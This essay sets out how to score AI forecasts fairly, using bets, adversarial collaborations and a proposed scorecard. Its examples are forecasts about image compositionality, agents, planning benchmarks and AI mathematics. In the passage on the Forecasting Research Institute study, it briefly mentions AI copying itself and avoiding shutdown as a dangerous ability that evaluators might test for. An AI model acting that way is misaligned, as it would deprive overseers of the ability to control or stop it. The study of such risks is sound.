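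People have also misremembered Amodei's forecast. He told Patel that he had made it eight or nine months earlier, but it had been about eleven. Fortune later gave the forecast period as six to nine months instead of three to six. Both errors give the forecast more time to come true. They may be ordinary slips, but the transcript is more reliable than memory.

### "I was almost right"

Tetlock also studied what experts say when they can't deny that a forecast failed. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes seven common defences. People who argue about agents use similar ones:

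| Defence | What it might sound like |
|---|---|
| The conditions weren't met | "I meant with a decent scaffold" |
| Something unexpected got in the way | "It would have happened without the chip shortage" |
| It almost happened | "The agent booked everything except the transfers" |
| Only the timing was off | "Agents will be doing this next year" |
| Nobody can predict such things | "AI is too chaotic to forecast" |
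| It was the right mistake to make | "Better too skeptical than taken in by hype" |
| Something unlikely happened | "I said 5%, and 5% isn't zero" |

Experts whose forecasts had failed relied on these defences much more than experts whose forecasts had come true. Some who had expected the Soviet Union to survive, for instance, argued that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. The experts who had been wrong also changed their minds less than their own earlier answers implied they should.

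Any of the defences can be true. The coup might have worked, and events given a 5% chance should happen about one time in 20. But people whose predictions came true rarely say they were almost wrong. Suppose an optimist gets six predictions right and four wrong, and two of the four almost came true. Adding half a point for each near miss raises the score from 60% to 70%. But if three of the six successes only just came true, taking half a point off for each lowers it to 55%. Anyone who wants credit for near misses should also accept the deduction for narrow successes.

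A scorer can accept "the conditions weren't met" as a defense if the original claim included the condition. Forecasters have to account for outside events. When the rocket company Blue Origin paused its tourist flights to concentrate on the Moon, Brooks wrote that external events "happen all the time" and usually delay new technology. He treats them as a reason to expect delays, which is more useful than citing them afterwards.

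### Keeping the original claim fixed

The first safeguard is a dated record, because memory is unreliable. The essay *Hindsight bias* also advises writing predictions down in advance. An independent archive should hold a copy, because even careful authors make mistakes. Brooks says he has never changed the text of his predictions, but his 2018 post gives 2022 as the earliest year for the first, restricted driverless taxi service, and his later tables give 2021. The difference doesn't affect the verdict and may be a copying error.

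The criteria should be locked at the same time. If a definition proves unclear, the scorer can add a dated amendment, as long as nobody knows the result yet. Once the result is known, the scorer gives the verdict under the old wording and applies the new wording only to later predictions. Someone who thinks remote helpers shouldn't count can then say so for every future taxi forecast, including those where the change helps the other side.

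The last safeguard is to use judges who don't know the outcomes, because telling people to ignore what they know isn't enough. Fischhoff and Beyth describe an earlier experiment in which people who knew what had happened tried to answer as if they didn't. Their answers were still closer to those of other people who knew than to those of people who didn't.

For Brooks's taxis, a scorer could give judges the 2018 prediction and short descriptions of several services without naming the companies. One service might have no remote staff, another might have remote staff who send advice every few miles, and a third might have remote staff who steer the cars. The judges would mark which services meet the prediction before the scorer tells them which one is Waymo's. Some judges would probably recognize Waymo anyway, so each judge should also say whether they did.

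## Settling disputes by bets and joint tests

Brooks wrote his taxi prediction alone, so years later he had to decide for himself what it meant. Two people who bet against each other have to agree on the wording first, and they usually name someone to rule on the result. The loser also pays, which discourages people from claiming more than they believe.

### Five pictures and $100

In June 2022, image generators could draw the things a prompt mentioned but often combined them wrongly. Scott Alexander asked OpenAI's DALL-E 2 for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid beside it, and got the right shapes and colours in the wrong places. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality. Alexander expected ordinary progress to fix the problem within months. His reader Vitor thought the generators failed because they lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving the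 problem was "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a general intelligence.

*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms that Alexander and his opponent agreed on. On 1 June 2025, the best image model available would draw ten images for each of five prompts. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was "correct in every particular". If the two disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

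*I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* reports that, by Alexander's count, Google's Imagen got three of the five prompts right. Imagen would not generate people, so he asked for robots instead, and he accepted one as a farmer because it wore a hat. Another Google model, Parti, got two prompts right and a third on the eleventh image, one more than the bet allowed.

After readers objected, Surge AI, a data-labeling company, had ten of its workers judge Imagen's pictures. Nine approved the best cat picture. They split five to five on the llama, because its bell looked more like a globe. Nobody thought the robot looked like a farmer. The company also showed workers the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts, and nobody guessed a farmer or a cathedral. Surge AI ruled against Alexander, who agreed to wait. The company described itself as optimistic about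 AI, which makes its ruling more believable.

| Prompt | Imagen, September 2022 (Alexander) | Imagen, September 2022 (Surge AI) | DALL-E 3, January 2024 (Surge AI) | GPT-4o, June 2025 (Gwern) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in a library, with a raven holding a key | No | No | No | Yes |
| Man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Child riding a llama with a bell on its tail | Yes | No | No | Yes |
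| Astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick | No | No | No | Yes |
| Farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Even the final verdict took some judgement. Gwern was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, while Surge AI's workers had marked Imagen down for an orange ball. The other four pictures were enough to win the bet either way.

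### How much does winning prove?

The terms were generous to the AI model. Suppose a model draws a correct image only one time in ten. Its chance of at least one correct image in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65.1%. Its chance of managing this on at least three of the five prompts is:

10 × 0.651³ × 0.349² + 5 × 0.651⁴ × 0.349 + 0.651⁵ ≈ 0.77

A model that gets 90% of its images wrong would therefore win the bet about 77% of the time. If it had only one attempt at each prompt, it would win less than 1% of the time.

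GPT-4o did much better than the bet required. Alexander reports that it drew all five pictures on the first try, which a model with a 10% success rate would do in one of every 100,000 such tests. Five successes out of five imply a success rate of at least 55% on prompts like these, at 95% confidence.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but not that AI had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained their models on them or on similar scenes. When Marcus asked GPT-4o for a new picture of five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, it failed four times in a row.

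Marcus is right that the bet's terms required much less than mastery of compositionality, although Alexander's post begins by describing the bet as being about whether AI would "master" it. GPT-4o also failed a harder prompt that Alexander wrote, about a fox with a newspaper, a basketball and a raven. Marcus was not changing his standard, since he had written in June 2022 that the general phenomenon mattered more than particular prompts.

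His evidence that GPT-4o was good only at familiar prompts is weaker. GPT-4o correctly drew another scene he tried, of a scientist at a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. He was also looking for failures, and he doesn't report how many prompts he tried. The stage picture was much harder than anything in the bet. A model that draws each character correctly 80% of the time would get all five right only 33% of the time. Four failures out of four are also compatible with a success rate as high as 53%.

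The bet was a reasonable test of Vitor's view but a poor test of Marcus's. In a 2022 passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Marcus had already accepted that newer models were more likely to get any given example right. He could have expected Alexander to win and still believed that the underlying problem would remain, so a win for Alexander couldn't show which of them was right.

Marcus offered Alexander a new bet that clear failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Marcus had found half a dozen in under an hour. But someone who tries 60 prompts in an hour will find six failures, on average, in a model that is right 90% of the time. In a fairer bet, a third person would write 100 prompts in advance, and the two sides would agree on the success rate that separates their views.

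### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage made a much broader bet on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027.

They expected that ordinary adults could do four of the tasks: follow a new film, follow a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learn almost any new video game within hours. Two tasks need expert skill: writing persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases and producing bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines. The other four are at the limit of human ability: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating mathematicians' proofs into a form that a computer can check.

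A panel of judges chosen by both men will decide, which can take months. The judges must decide whether each task is feasible at a modest cost, with a suggested limit of about $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks of work per task. Developers may adapt a system to a task to some degree, but ten completely separate systems don't count. A task can count as feasible even if nobody has tried it, for example because it has no commercial value. This rule is fair to Brundage, but the judges may have to guess what a system could have done.

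Marcus and Brundage have since amended the terms. They specified that the biographies and obituaries should match the length and quality of those in the New York Times. They also softened the mathematics task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. The AI now has to translate proofs from 20 papers in different areas, and the papers should rely only on theorems and definitions that are already in formal libraries or can be traced back to them with limited extra reading. But the AI has to get all 20 right, so a system that succeeds on 95% of such papers would have only a 36% chance of passing. It would need a success rate of nearly 97% for an even chance.

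### What 10:1 odds reveal

If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If *p* is the probability that AI can do at least eight tasks, Brundage can expect to gain when:

2,000*p* > 20,000(1 − *p*), so *p* > 20,000 / 22,000 ≈ 91%

To take his side of the bet, Marcus only has to think the chance of success is below 91%. Someone 85% sure that AI would do eight tasks could sensibly take that side, with an expected gain of 0.15 × $20,000 − 0.85 × $2,000, or $1,300. The odds are therefore good evidence that Brundage was very confident, but almost no evidence of what Marcus believed. The two men later added a note warning readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. His separate forecast in *2025 in AI predictions*, that no system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025,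 is better evidence.

Even Brundage's 91% is approximate, because both men promised to donate their full stakes whoever wins, so the bet decides only who chooses the charities. If Brundage thinks a dollar given to Marcus's charity does 80% as much good as a dollar given to his own, he is effectively risking $4,000 to gain $400. The break-even point is still 91%, but a small stake is weaker evidence of belief, especially when the bet also brings publicity.

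In an early snapshot of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance. Compared with that forecast, a 91% forecast would score 1.68 points higher on the logarithmic score if he wins and 2.22 points lower if he doesn't.

Brundage also needs at least one of the three hardest tasks (the books, the screenplays or the discoveries), because there are only seven others. If each of those seven has a 95% chance of success, each of the hardest three has a 30% chance, and the results are independent, he wins about 52% of the time. To have a 91% chance of winning, he would need a 73% chance on each of the hardest three. Marcus could therefore win even if AI could do everything on the list that most people can do.

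### Where the tasks stand in late 2026

In his first reaction to GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums thread started by gleem, quotes the remark. This is one bettor's opinion, and the judges don't have to rule until after the deadline. It also predates the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

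For four of the tasks, earlier examples give some idea of how close AI has come:

| Task | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Learn almost any new video game | GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning preserved | A test on ordinary commercial games |
| Translate 20 proofs | Claude and Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean | A test on 20 existing papers |
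| Make a Nobel-calibre discovery | OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem | A ruling on whether mathematics counts, and on how much people contributed |
| Write a bug-free program | Claude wrote a C compiler | The compiler passed most of the standard tests, but not all |

The mathematics task looks closest to feasible. A system that can write millions of lines of correct Lean could probably translate 20 suitable papers within the budget, although nobody knows whether it would get all 20 right. The video game task may be nearly as close. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, but those games are simple, and in August agents still couldn't match a top player at Slay the Spire 2. Marcus's "none" may therefore be out of date, at least if the judges ask what is feasible. It is much less certain whether Brundage can get to eight.

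### Two skeptics who conceded early

In April 2022, someone argued on the forum LessWrong that there was a more than 30% chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote with Thiergart) and Tamay Besiroglu thought this was far too high. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven milestones and bet that AI would reach no more than one of them:

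- more than 80% on every subject in MMLU, a test of general knowledge
- more than 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
- more than 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming benchmark
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a training run that used $1 billion of hardware or more than 10³⁰ calculations
- a robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed
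- a self-driving Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against their $500, with a deadline of 1 January 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger risked $1,500 to win $500, with a deadline of 1 January 2030.

Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, years before either deadline. They conceded because they expected to lose, so a scorer should still check the milestones when the deadlines pass. The Olympiad milestone looks met in substance, since language models reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

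Barnett's explanation of his mistakes is more useful than the result. He had relied on descriptions of MATH as very difficult, but when he downloaded the problems he estimated that about 80% were routine. The earlier record of 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, already an old model. On APPS, programs could pass the tests without being correct. Spending on training had been growing fast enough to reach the $1 billion milestone in time. He still thought he had been right about the dishwashing robot.

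The odds also didn't match the original dispute. Helm-Burger needed to be more than 75% sure of winning, while the post had claimed only a 30% chance of danger. Critics pointed out that someone could believe the post and still refuse the bet. Barnett and Besiroglu replied that their milestones were much easier to reach than dangerous AI, so people who feared the danger should have thought them very likely. That is a fair answer, but it also means that reaching the milestones would be weak evidence of danger. Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet when he made it, but he took it because he needed only a 25% chance of winning at those odds.

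Even a person certain of beating Barnett and Besiroglu would have earned less than 4% a year on the $1,500. People who expected disaster had another reason to refuse, because money paid in 2030 is worthless to someone who expects to be dead by then. The economist Bryan Caplan solved part of this problem in a bet with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky by paying first. Yudkowsky repays Caplan, with Caplan's winnings, only if the world survives until 2030.

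Losing the bet partly changed Barnett's mind. Over about two years, his median date for AI that radically transforms human life moved from around 2070 to 2047. He still expected a long delay between impressive test scores and large effects on the world, which the bet hadn't tested.

### Designing a test together

An adversarial collaboration is a study that people who disagree design together and agree in advance to accept as a test. For a dispute about agents, it could go like this:

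1. Each side explains the other's view until the other side accepts the explanation.
2. They look for a crux, a question whose answer would change at least one side's mind.
3. Each side writes down how likely it thinks each answer is, and what it would believe afterwards.
4. They agree on the systems, tasks, budget and judges, and a neutral team runs the test.
5. They publish the result whatever it is, with separate interpretations if they still disagree.

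The third step shows whether a test is worth running. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%. They would still say 3% after a deadly cyberattack, so a question about cyberattacks is useless as a crux for them.

Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 10% chance that agents will handle most holiday bookings by 2030, and an optimist thinks there is a 60% chance. They consider a test in which an agent has to book 90 out of 100 holidays correctly.

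| | Chance the agent passes | Belief if it passes | Belief if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 30% | 24% | 4% |
| Optimist | 80% | 65% | 40% |

Each person's answers, weighted by how likely they think each result is, have to average out to their current belief. For the skeptic, 0.30 × 24% + 0.70 × 4% = 10%, and for the optimist, 0.80 × 65% + 0.20 × 40% = 60%. The gap between them would shrink from 50 percentage points to 41 if the agent passes and 36 if it fails, so the test is worth running but won't end the argument.

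### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute tried this approach on a harder question in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project with 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who doubted it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The worried group were experts on AI risk or related subjects. The participants read background material, made forecasts, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds.

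The typical skeptic's forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the typical worried participant's from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their forecasts didn't attribute the change to the other side's arguments. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they still disagreed. The participants also worked hard, with the skeptics putting in a median of 80 hours and the worried group 31.

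One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. Questions about progress in many AI abilities, or about AI's near-term effects on the economy, weren't strong cruxes.

Despite their different forecasts of catastrophe, both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would be better than people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. A bet on what agents can do in 2030 would not have tested most of that disagreement.

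The study, later published in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), is a reason not to expect too much from debate. But its participants were selected for their extreme disagreement about an event that may be decades away, and they had no new experiment to look at. A dispute about whether an agent can book a holiday should be easier to settle, because both sides can watch it try.

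### When a joint test works better than a bet

A bet works well when both sides already agree on what would count and the answer will become public anyway. It also takes little time. Alexander and Vitor agreed on their terms in a comment thread, while the AI risk study took its participants roughly 1,200 hours, judging by the medians.

A joint test is better when people agree about what happened but not about why. Alexander thinks image models fail on long prompts because they can't process every detail at once, and that they would succeed if they drew one part at a time and checked the prompt as they went. Marcus thinks the failures come from deeper limits of language models. A neutral team could write 200 new prompts with two to eight details each, keep them secret, and give them to the same model with and without a scaffold that makes it work step by step. If the scaffold removed most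 of the failures on long prompts, that would support Alexander. If the model still mixed up which object had which property, Marcus would have the better case.

Joint tests also help when neither side trusts the other to run the test alone. Someone who wants agents to succeed may keep improving the scaffold until they do, while someone who expects failure may stop at the first bad result. A team whose members expect different results, as CRUX aims to be, can agree on the number of attempts and the budget beforehand. They may still need an outside judge, because people who have argued about a question for years can disagree even about whether the agent did the task.

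## A scorecard applied to four claims

The steps described so far fit into one scorecard with a row for each claim. It is a new proposal, not an established standard, and these rules bind whoever fills it in:

- Copy the claim with its date, conditions and hedges.
- Write the readings, choose the main one and name a judge before looking up the result.
- Test the kind of system the speaker was talking about.
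- Fix the success rate in advance, and call the result undecided if the confidence interval includes it.
- Count all the attempts, money and human help behind a success.
- Use evidence that fits the claim, so that sales figures don't decide a question about ability.
- Take the baseline from forecasts people made beforehand, or show several baselines.
- Turn hedges into numbers with a fixed table, and give no points for "may" or "could".
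- Wait for the deadline, and give no credit for being nearly right or right at the wrong time.
- Before publishing a verdict, imagine that someone on the other side made the claim, and check that the ruling would be the same.

The first claim comes from Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University. In September 2023 he wrote in Communications of the ACM that nothing in his group's studies showed GPT-4 to be "capable of generating executable plans autonomously". In February 2024, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification".

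The next two claims date from 31 December 2024, the day after Gary Marcus made his bet with Miles Brundage. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus wrote that agents would be "endlessly hyped" in 2025 but "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". He also wrote that "no single system will solve more than 4" of the ten tasks in the bet by the end of 2025.

The fourth claim is from the mathematician Keith Devlin's column *How Will the New AI Impact Mathematics Research?*, which Math Values published on 5 March 2024. Devlin argued that there are "aspects to mathematical discovery that a LLM cannot achieve". He called an original result by a language model "not impossible (though perhaps highly unlikely)".

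The first half of the scorecard sets the terms:

| Claim | System | What would refute it (main reading) | Success rate | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models can't plan by themselves | A language model without tools | It solves planning problems with disguised wording | 50% | None |
| Agents will be far from reliable | Any agent on sale in 2025 | It does everyday tasks in several kinds of office work | 80% | A person's pay |
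| No system will do more than four tasks | One system, with some tailoring | It does five of the ten | As the bet's judges would rule | About $1 million and ten person-weeks per task |
| Models are highly unlikely to produce original mathematics | A language model with general tools | It finds a new theorem, with ideas of its own | One success | None |

The results of these four claims were already public, so the example shows how the scorecard works but isn't a fair test of the speakers.

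### Kambhampati and PlanBench

*PlanBench* (2022) tests whether a model can find a series of actions that leads from a starting position to a goal. Its best-known problems are about stacking blocks. The model reads the rules and the blocks' starting and goal positions, then writes a plan, and a program checks whether the plan works. Kambhampati's group has retested new models on the same 600 problems, which have three to five blocks and need two to 16 steps.

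GPT-4 solved about a third of the Blocksworld problems. To test whether it was planning or recalling similar plans from its training data, the researchers renamed the actions and objects, creating Mystery Blocksworld. The logic stays the same, so ordinary planning software can still solve the problems easily, but a model that relies on familiar words should fail. GPT-4's score dropped to 4%, and it reached only 10% even when given a key to the new names.

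| Model | Test | Ordinary wording | Disguised wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | PlanBench | 35% | 4% |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | PlanBench | 63% | 4% |
| o1-preview | PlanBench | 98% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 360 harder problems | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 360 harder problems | 57% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 360 harder problems | 65% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 360 harder problems | 68% | 64% |
| Best ordinary planner | 360 harder problems | 65% | 65% |

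The jump came in September 2024 with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested it within a week of its release. They suspected the model might have seen the Mystery wording, so they made a new disguise from random strings, and the model's score fell to 37%. On 110 undisguised problems with six to 20 blocks, it scored only 24%.

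The harder problems in the table come from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), which tested models without tools on 45 new problems in each of eight areas, including some with hundreds of blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning identified four of the eight areas despite the disguise, so it may have drawn on problems from its training. But in the other four areas, it solved 141 problems with ordinary wording and only seven fewer with the disguise.

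This is strong evidence against the general claim, because it uses Kambhampati's own test. He had argued that the sharp drop in GPT-4's score when problems were disguised pointed to retrieval, and the newest models' scores hardly drop. At the 50% threshold, o1-preview's 53% leaves the claim undecided, since its confidence interval runs from 49% to 57%. Gemini 3 Pro's 56% in 2025 refutes the claim on the main reading, since its interval of 51% to 62% is entirely above the threshold.

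Kambhampati's group has a reasonable defence. Valmeekam and colleagues call o1 a "Large Reasoning Model" and treat it as a different kind of system from the language models they had written about. They conceded at once that it was a huge improvement, and OpenAI had also presented o1 as a fresh start. The claim holds for the models they tested in 2023 and early 2024. But they also guess that o1 is a language model with extra training and more time to reason. Someone who tells a manager today that "language models can't plan" will leave the impression that this includes reasoning models.

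The score depends on whether the claim is read as "cannot" or "unlikely". The 2024 paper says that models cannot plan, but it also calls it "unlikely that they will have System 2 competencies by themselves" (System 2 is psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking). If "unlikely" means a 20% chance, the claim loses 0.92 points against a baseline of 50% and 1.39 against a baseline of 80%. If "cannot" means a 5% chance, it loses 2.30 points against the 50% baseline. The baselines are assumptions, because no forecast from the time has turned up.

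Allowing tools changes the question. Kambhampati and colleagues accepted that models could help with planning. They recommended pairing a model with a program that checks its plans, a combination that had solved 82% of a sample of the block problems. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had models write Python programs that solve a whole class of problems. Those programs solved more problems than ordinary planners did within the same time and memory. They sometimes did better when the problems used meaningless symbols, with "at dog kitchen" rewritten as "p2 o1 o3", which is a further argument against the idea that models only recall familiar wording.

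Raising the threshold to 95% reverses the verdict. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in one area, but that shows only that its success rate there is at least 94%. In another area, it solved 16 of 45. Models also struggle with some newer tests. In *MindTopo* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, every model did worse at planning than at answering questions, and the best planning average was 60%.

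The skeptics are still clearly right about how much computing power the models use. Ordinary planners solve some of the harder problems in seconds on a single processor, while the models need huge clusters of chips.

### Marcus on agents in 2025

Nobody disputes that agents were hyped. Newport recalls that Marc Benioff of Salesforce promised a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. The scorer therefore only has to decide whether agents were far from reliable. Because Marcus wrote "far from", an agent that was close to reliable would also count against him, so the threshold is 80%.

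On that reading he was right. In the Remote Labor Index that October, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the freelance projects. On OSWorld, the test of simple computer tasks, the top score at the end of the year was 72.6%. That score is less clearly "far from reliable", and it would have counted against him if the threshold had been 70%. Newport also found that no product did for other kinds of work what Claude Code and Codex did for programming.

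Programming makes the claim difficult to score, because it is hard to call something millions of people do for a living a "very narrow" use. By METR's estimate, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an even chance of completing programming tasks that take a person more than five hours. If programming counts as a broad use, Marcus was wrong at a 50% threshold but right at 95%, where the model's horizon would be only about four to 24 minutes, depending on which of the curves described earlier fits best.

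The exception for narrow uses is so loose that an optimist could have written it. A reader of Marcus's newsletter rewrote the forecasts in the voice of an AI enthusiast, predicting that agents "could function reliably in certain use cases", and both versions fit what happened.

Marcus listed the forecast under "high confidence", which the scorecard counts as 95%. Even the optimistic forecasters in the AI Digest survey typically expected a score of only 60% on OSWorld. They probably gave reliable agents no more than a 10% chance. If so, Marcus gains at most 0.05 points against them. He gains 0.64 against someone who believed the companies' announcements and put the chance at 50%.

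In *six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence forecasts for 2025 as correct. That is 94%, so his confidence was about right if he scored them fairly. But the list includes two forecasts that few observers would have bet against: that copyright lawsuits would continue and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce.

Two weeks into the year, Marcus made a bolder claim in *AI agents hype versus reality redux*. He wrote that agents would eventually do a huge share of knowledge work, but "probably not this decade, except in narrow use cases". This is a separate forecast and stays open until the end of the decade.

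The same rules apply to optimistic forecasts from 2025. Sam Altman's forecast that agents might "join the workforce" gets no points either way, because of the "might". @kimmonismus wrote that Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs if it had six more months to improve. That didn't happen, so the forecast loses three points if we treat an unqualified "will" as 95% and use a baseline of 1%.

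### Four of the ten bet tasks

*2025 in AI predictions* marks Marcus's other forecast as correct, judging that AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task but not four of the ten tasks. Marcus agreed, and thought AI might not have done any of them. Nobody seems to have run the tests, so the evidence is the opinion of two commentators, one of them Marcus himself. The bet's judges have no reason to rule on what was possible in 2025.

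The verdict is still fairly safe because overturning it would have required a single system to do five tasks. Only four tasks were within an ordinary adult's reach, so the system would also have had to do at least one at expert level or above.

Changing "a single system" to "several systems between them" would make the forecast bolder, but it would probably still be correct. Counting a task as solved after one success in many attempts could matter more. A 2025 model could surely have written *some* legal briefs without inventing a case, and some accurate obituaries. But Marcus added that he wouldn't be shocked if AI had "reliably solved" none of the tasks, so he didn't mean to count occasional successes.

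Marcus earns little for being right. There is no recorded forecast of how many tasks AI would do by the end of 2025, and Brundage's confidence concerned 2027. If informed observers gave AI a 10% chance of doing five tasks, Marcus gains 0.05 points, and if they gave it 20%, he gains 0.17. An optimist who flatly predicted five tasks would have lost between 2.8 and 2.9 points.

### Devlin on original mathematics

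Devlin's reason was that mathematics grows out of people's experience of the world. Numbers began as a way of counting things, and mathematicians have since built further abstractions on them. He wrote that language models process strings of symbols, not their meanings. He traced his doubts about AI partly to Hubert Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do*.

His column contains at least three claims. He wrote that long-standing problems such as the Riemann hypothesis "may be" beyond AI, which is too vague to score. He called an original result by a language model highly unlikely, which the scorecard treats as a probability of about 10%. He also guessed that models would soon give mathematicians valuable help with problems like the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude's work with Levent Alpöge showed that he was right.

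The claim about original results was probably wrong by April 2026. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that AI had found results as good as those in professional journals, sometimes forming a conjecture, proving it and checking the proof with little human help. The computer-checked proofs about Navier–Stokes in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November made the case against the claim much stronger.

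People still have to judge whether the ideas are original. When OpenAI announced a proof in May, the number theorist Arul Shankar said that models were "capable of having original ingenious ideas", according to Physics World. The former mathematician David Bessis objected that such successes rest on a mistaken view of mathematics as churning out theorems. That objection is about whether theorems are the point of mathematics, so it doesn't make these theorems less new.

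A stricter reading requires new theories, not just new theorems. In August 2026, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company's model "isn't building new branches of mathematics", as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* also said that models hadn't developed conceptually new theories, but guessed that they would "sooner rather than later". Devlin's phrase "aspects to mathematical discovery" fits the stricter reading, so that part of his claim still holds.

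Some skeptics set the stricter standard before the biggest results, so they can fairly hold AI to it. Misra (2025) argued in *Language models* that a model trained only on physics from before 1915 could connect existing results but would never derive Einstein's relativity. Zahavy (2026) granted in *LLMs can't jump* that AI was rapidly mastering formal proof but held that it couldn't invent new explanations. Someone who first asked for new theories after the Riemann proof would be raising the standard after the fact.

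The date of scoring matters too. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". A scorer who had read Devlin's "may be" as a prediction would have found it unrefuted that month and seriously in doubt by the end of November.

*Bad at Arithmetic, Promising at Math* provides one baseline, a 30% chance that a reasonable journal would publish a mainly AI-written proof by 2030. A 2025 bet provides another. Two people staked $1,000 each on whether AI would produce any interesting mathematics by the end of 2030, which suggests a probability of around 50%. Neither question matches Devlin's exactly. He loses 1.10 points against the first baseline and 1.61 against the second.

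Yann LeCun made a similar claim with less hedging. On the Big Technology Podcast in March 2025, he said that language models "in their purest form" are "incapable of inventing new things". If the scorer reads that as a 5% chance that they can, he would lose 2.30 points against the 50% baseline, unless models that reason at length or use tools don't count as "pure". The scorer should first check the recording, because the online transcript has LeCun saying that models "hallucinate facts that are true", which is almost certainly a transcription error.

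Optimists have been wrong about mathematics too. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did. OpenAI's agents solved one about eight months after the deadline, too late to count. Against a baseline of 5%, McLau loses 0.87 points, nearly as much as Kambhampati loses for his hedged claim.

### The completed scorecard

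| Claim | Evidence | Baseline chance that AI would succeed | Verdict | Points | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models can't plan by themselves | Benchmarks with automatic checking | 50% to 80% (assumed) | Refuted in 2025 | −0.92 to −1.39 | Proof that the models had trained on the test problems |
| Agents will be far from reliable | Benchmarks and users' reports | 10% to 50% (estimated) | Correct | +0.05 to +0.64 | A 2025 agent that passes 80% in several kinds of office work |
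| No system will do more than four tasks | Two commentators' opinions | 10% to 20% (assumed) | Correct | +0.05 to +0.17 | A 2025 system that passes five tasks when someone tests it |
| Models are highly unlikely to produce original mathematics | Checked proofs and mathematicians' opinions | 30% to 50% (from related forecasts) | Refuted in 2026 | −1.10 to −1.61 | Evidence that the main ideas came from people or earlier papers |

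Changing a single setting can reverse some of these verdicts but not others:

| Claim | Change | New verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Models can't plan by themselves | Allow a program that checks plans | False from the start, but nobody on Kambhampati's team claimed it |
| | Require 95% success | Still standing |
| | Leave out reasoning models | Still standing |
| Agents will be far from reliable | Require 50% success, and count programming as a broad use | Refuted |
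| | Require 95% success | Correct |
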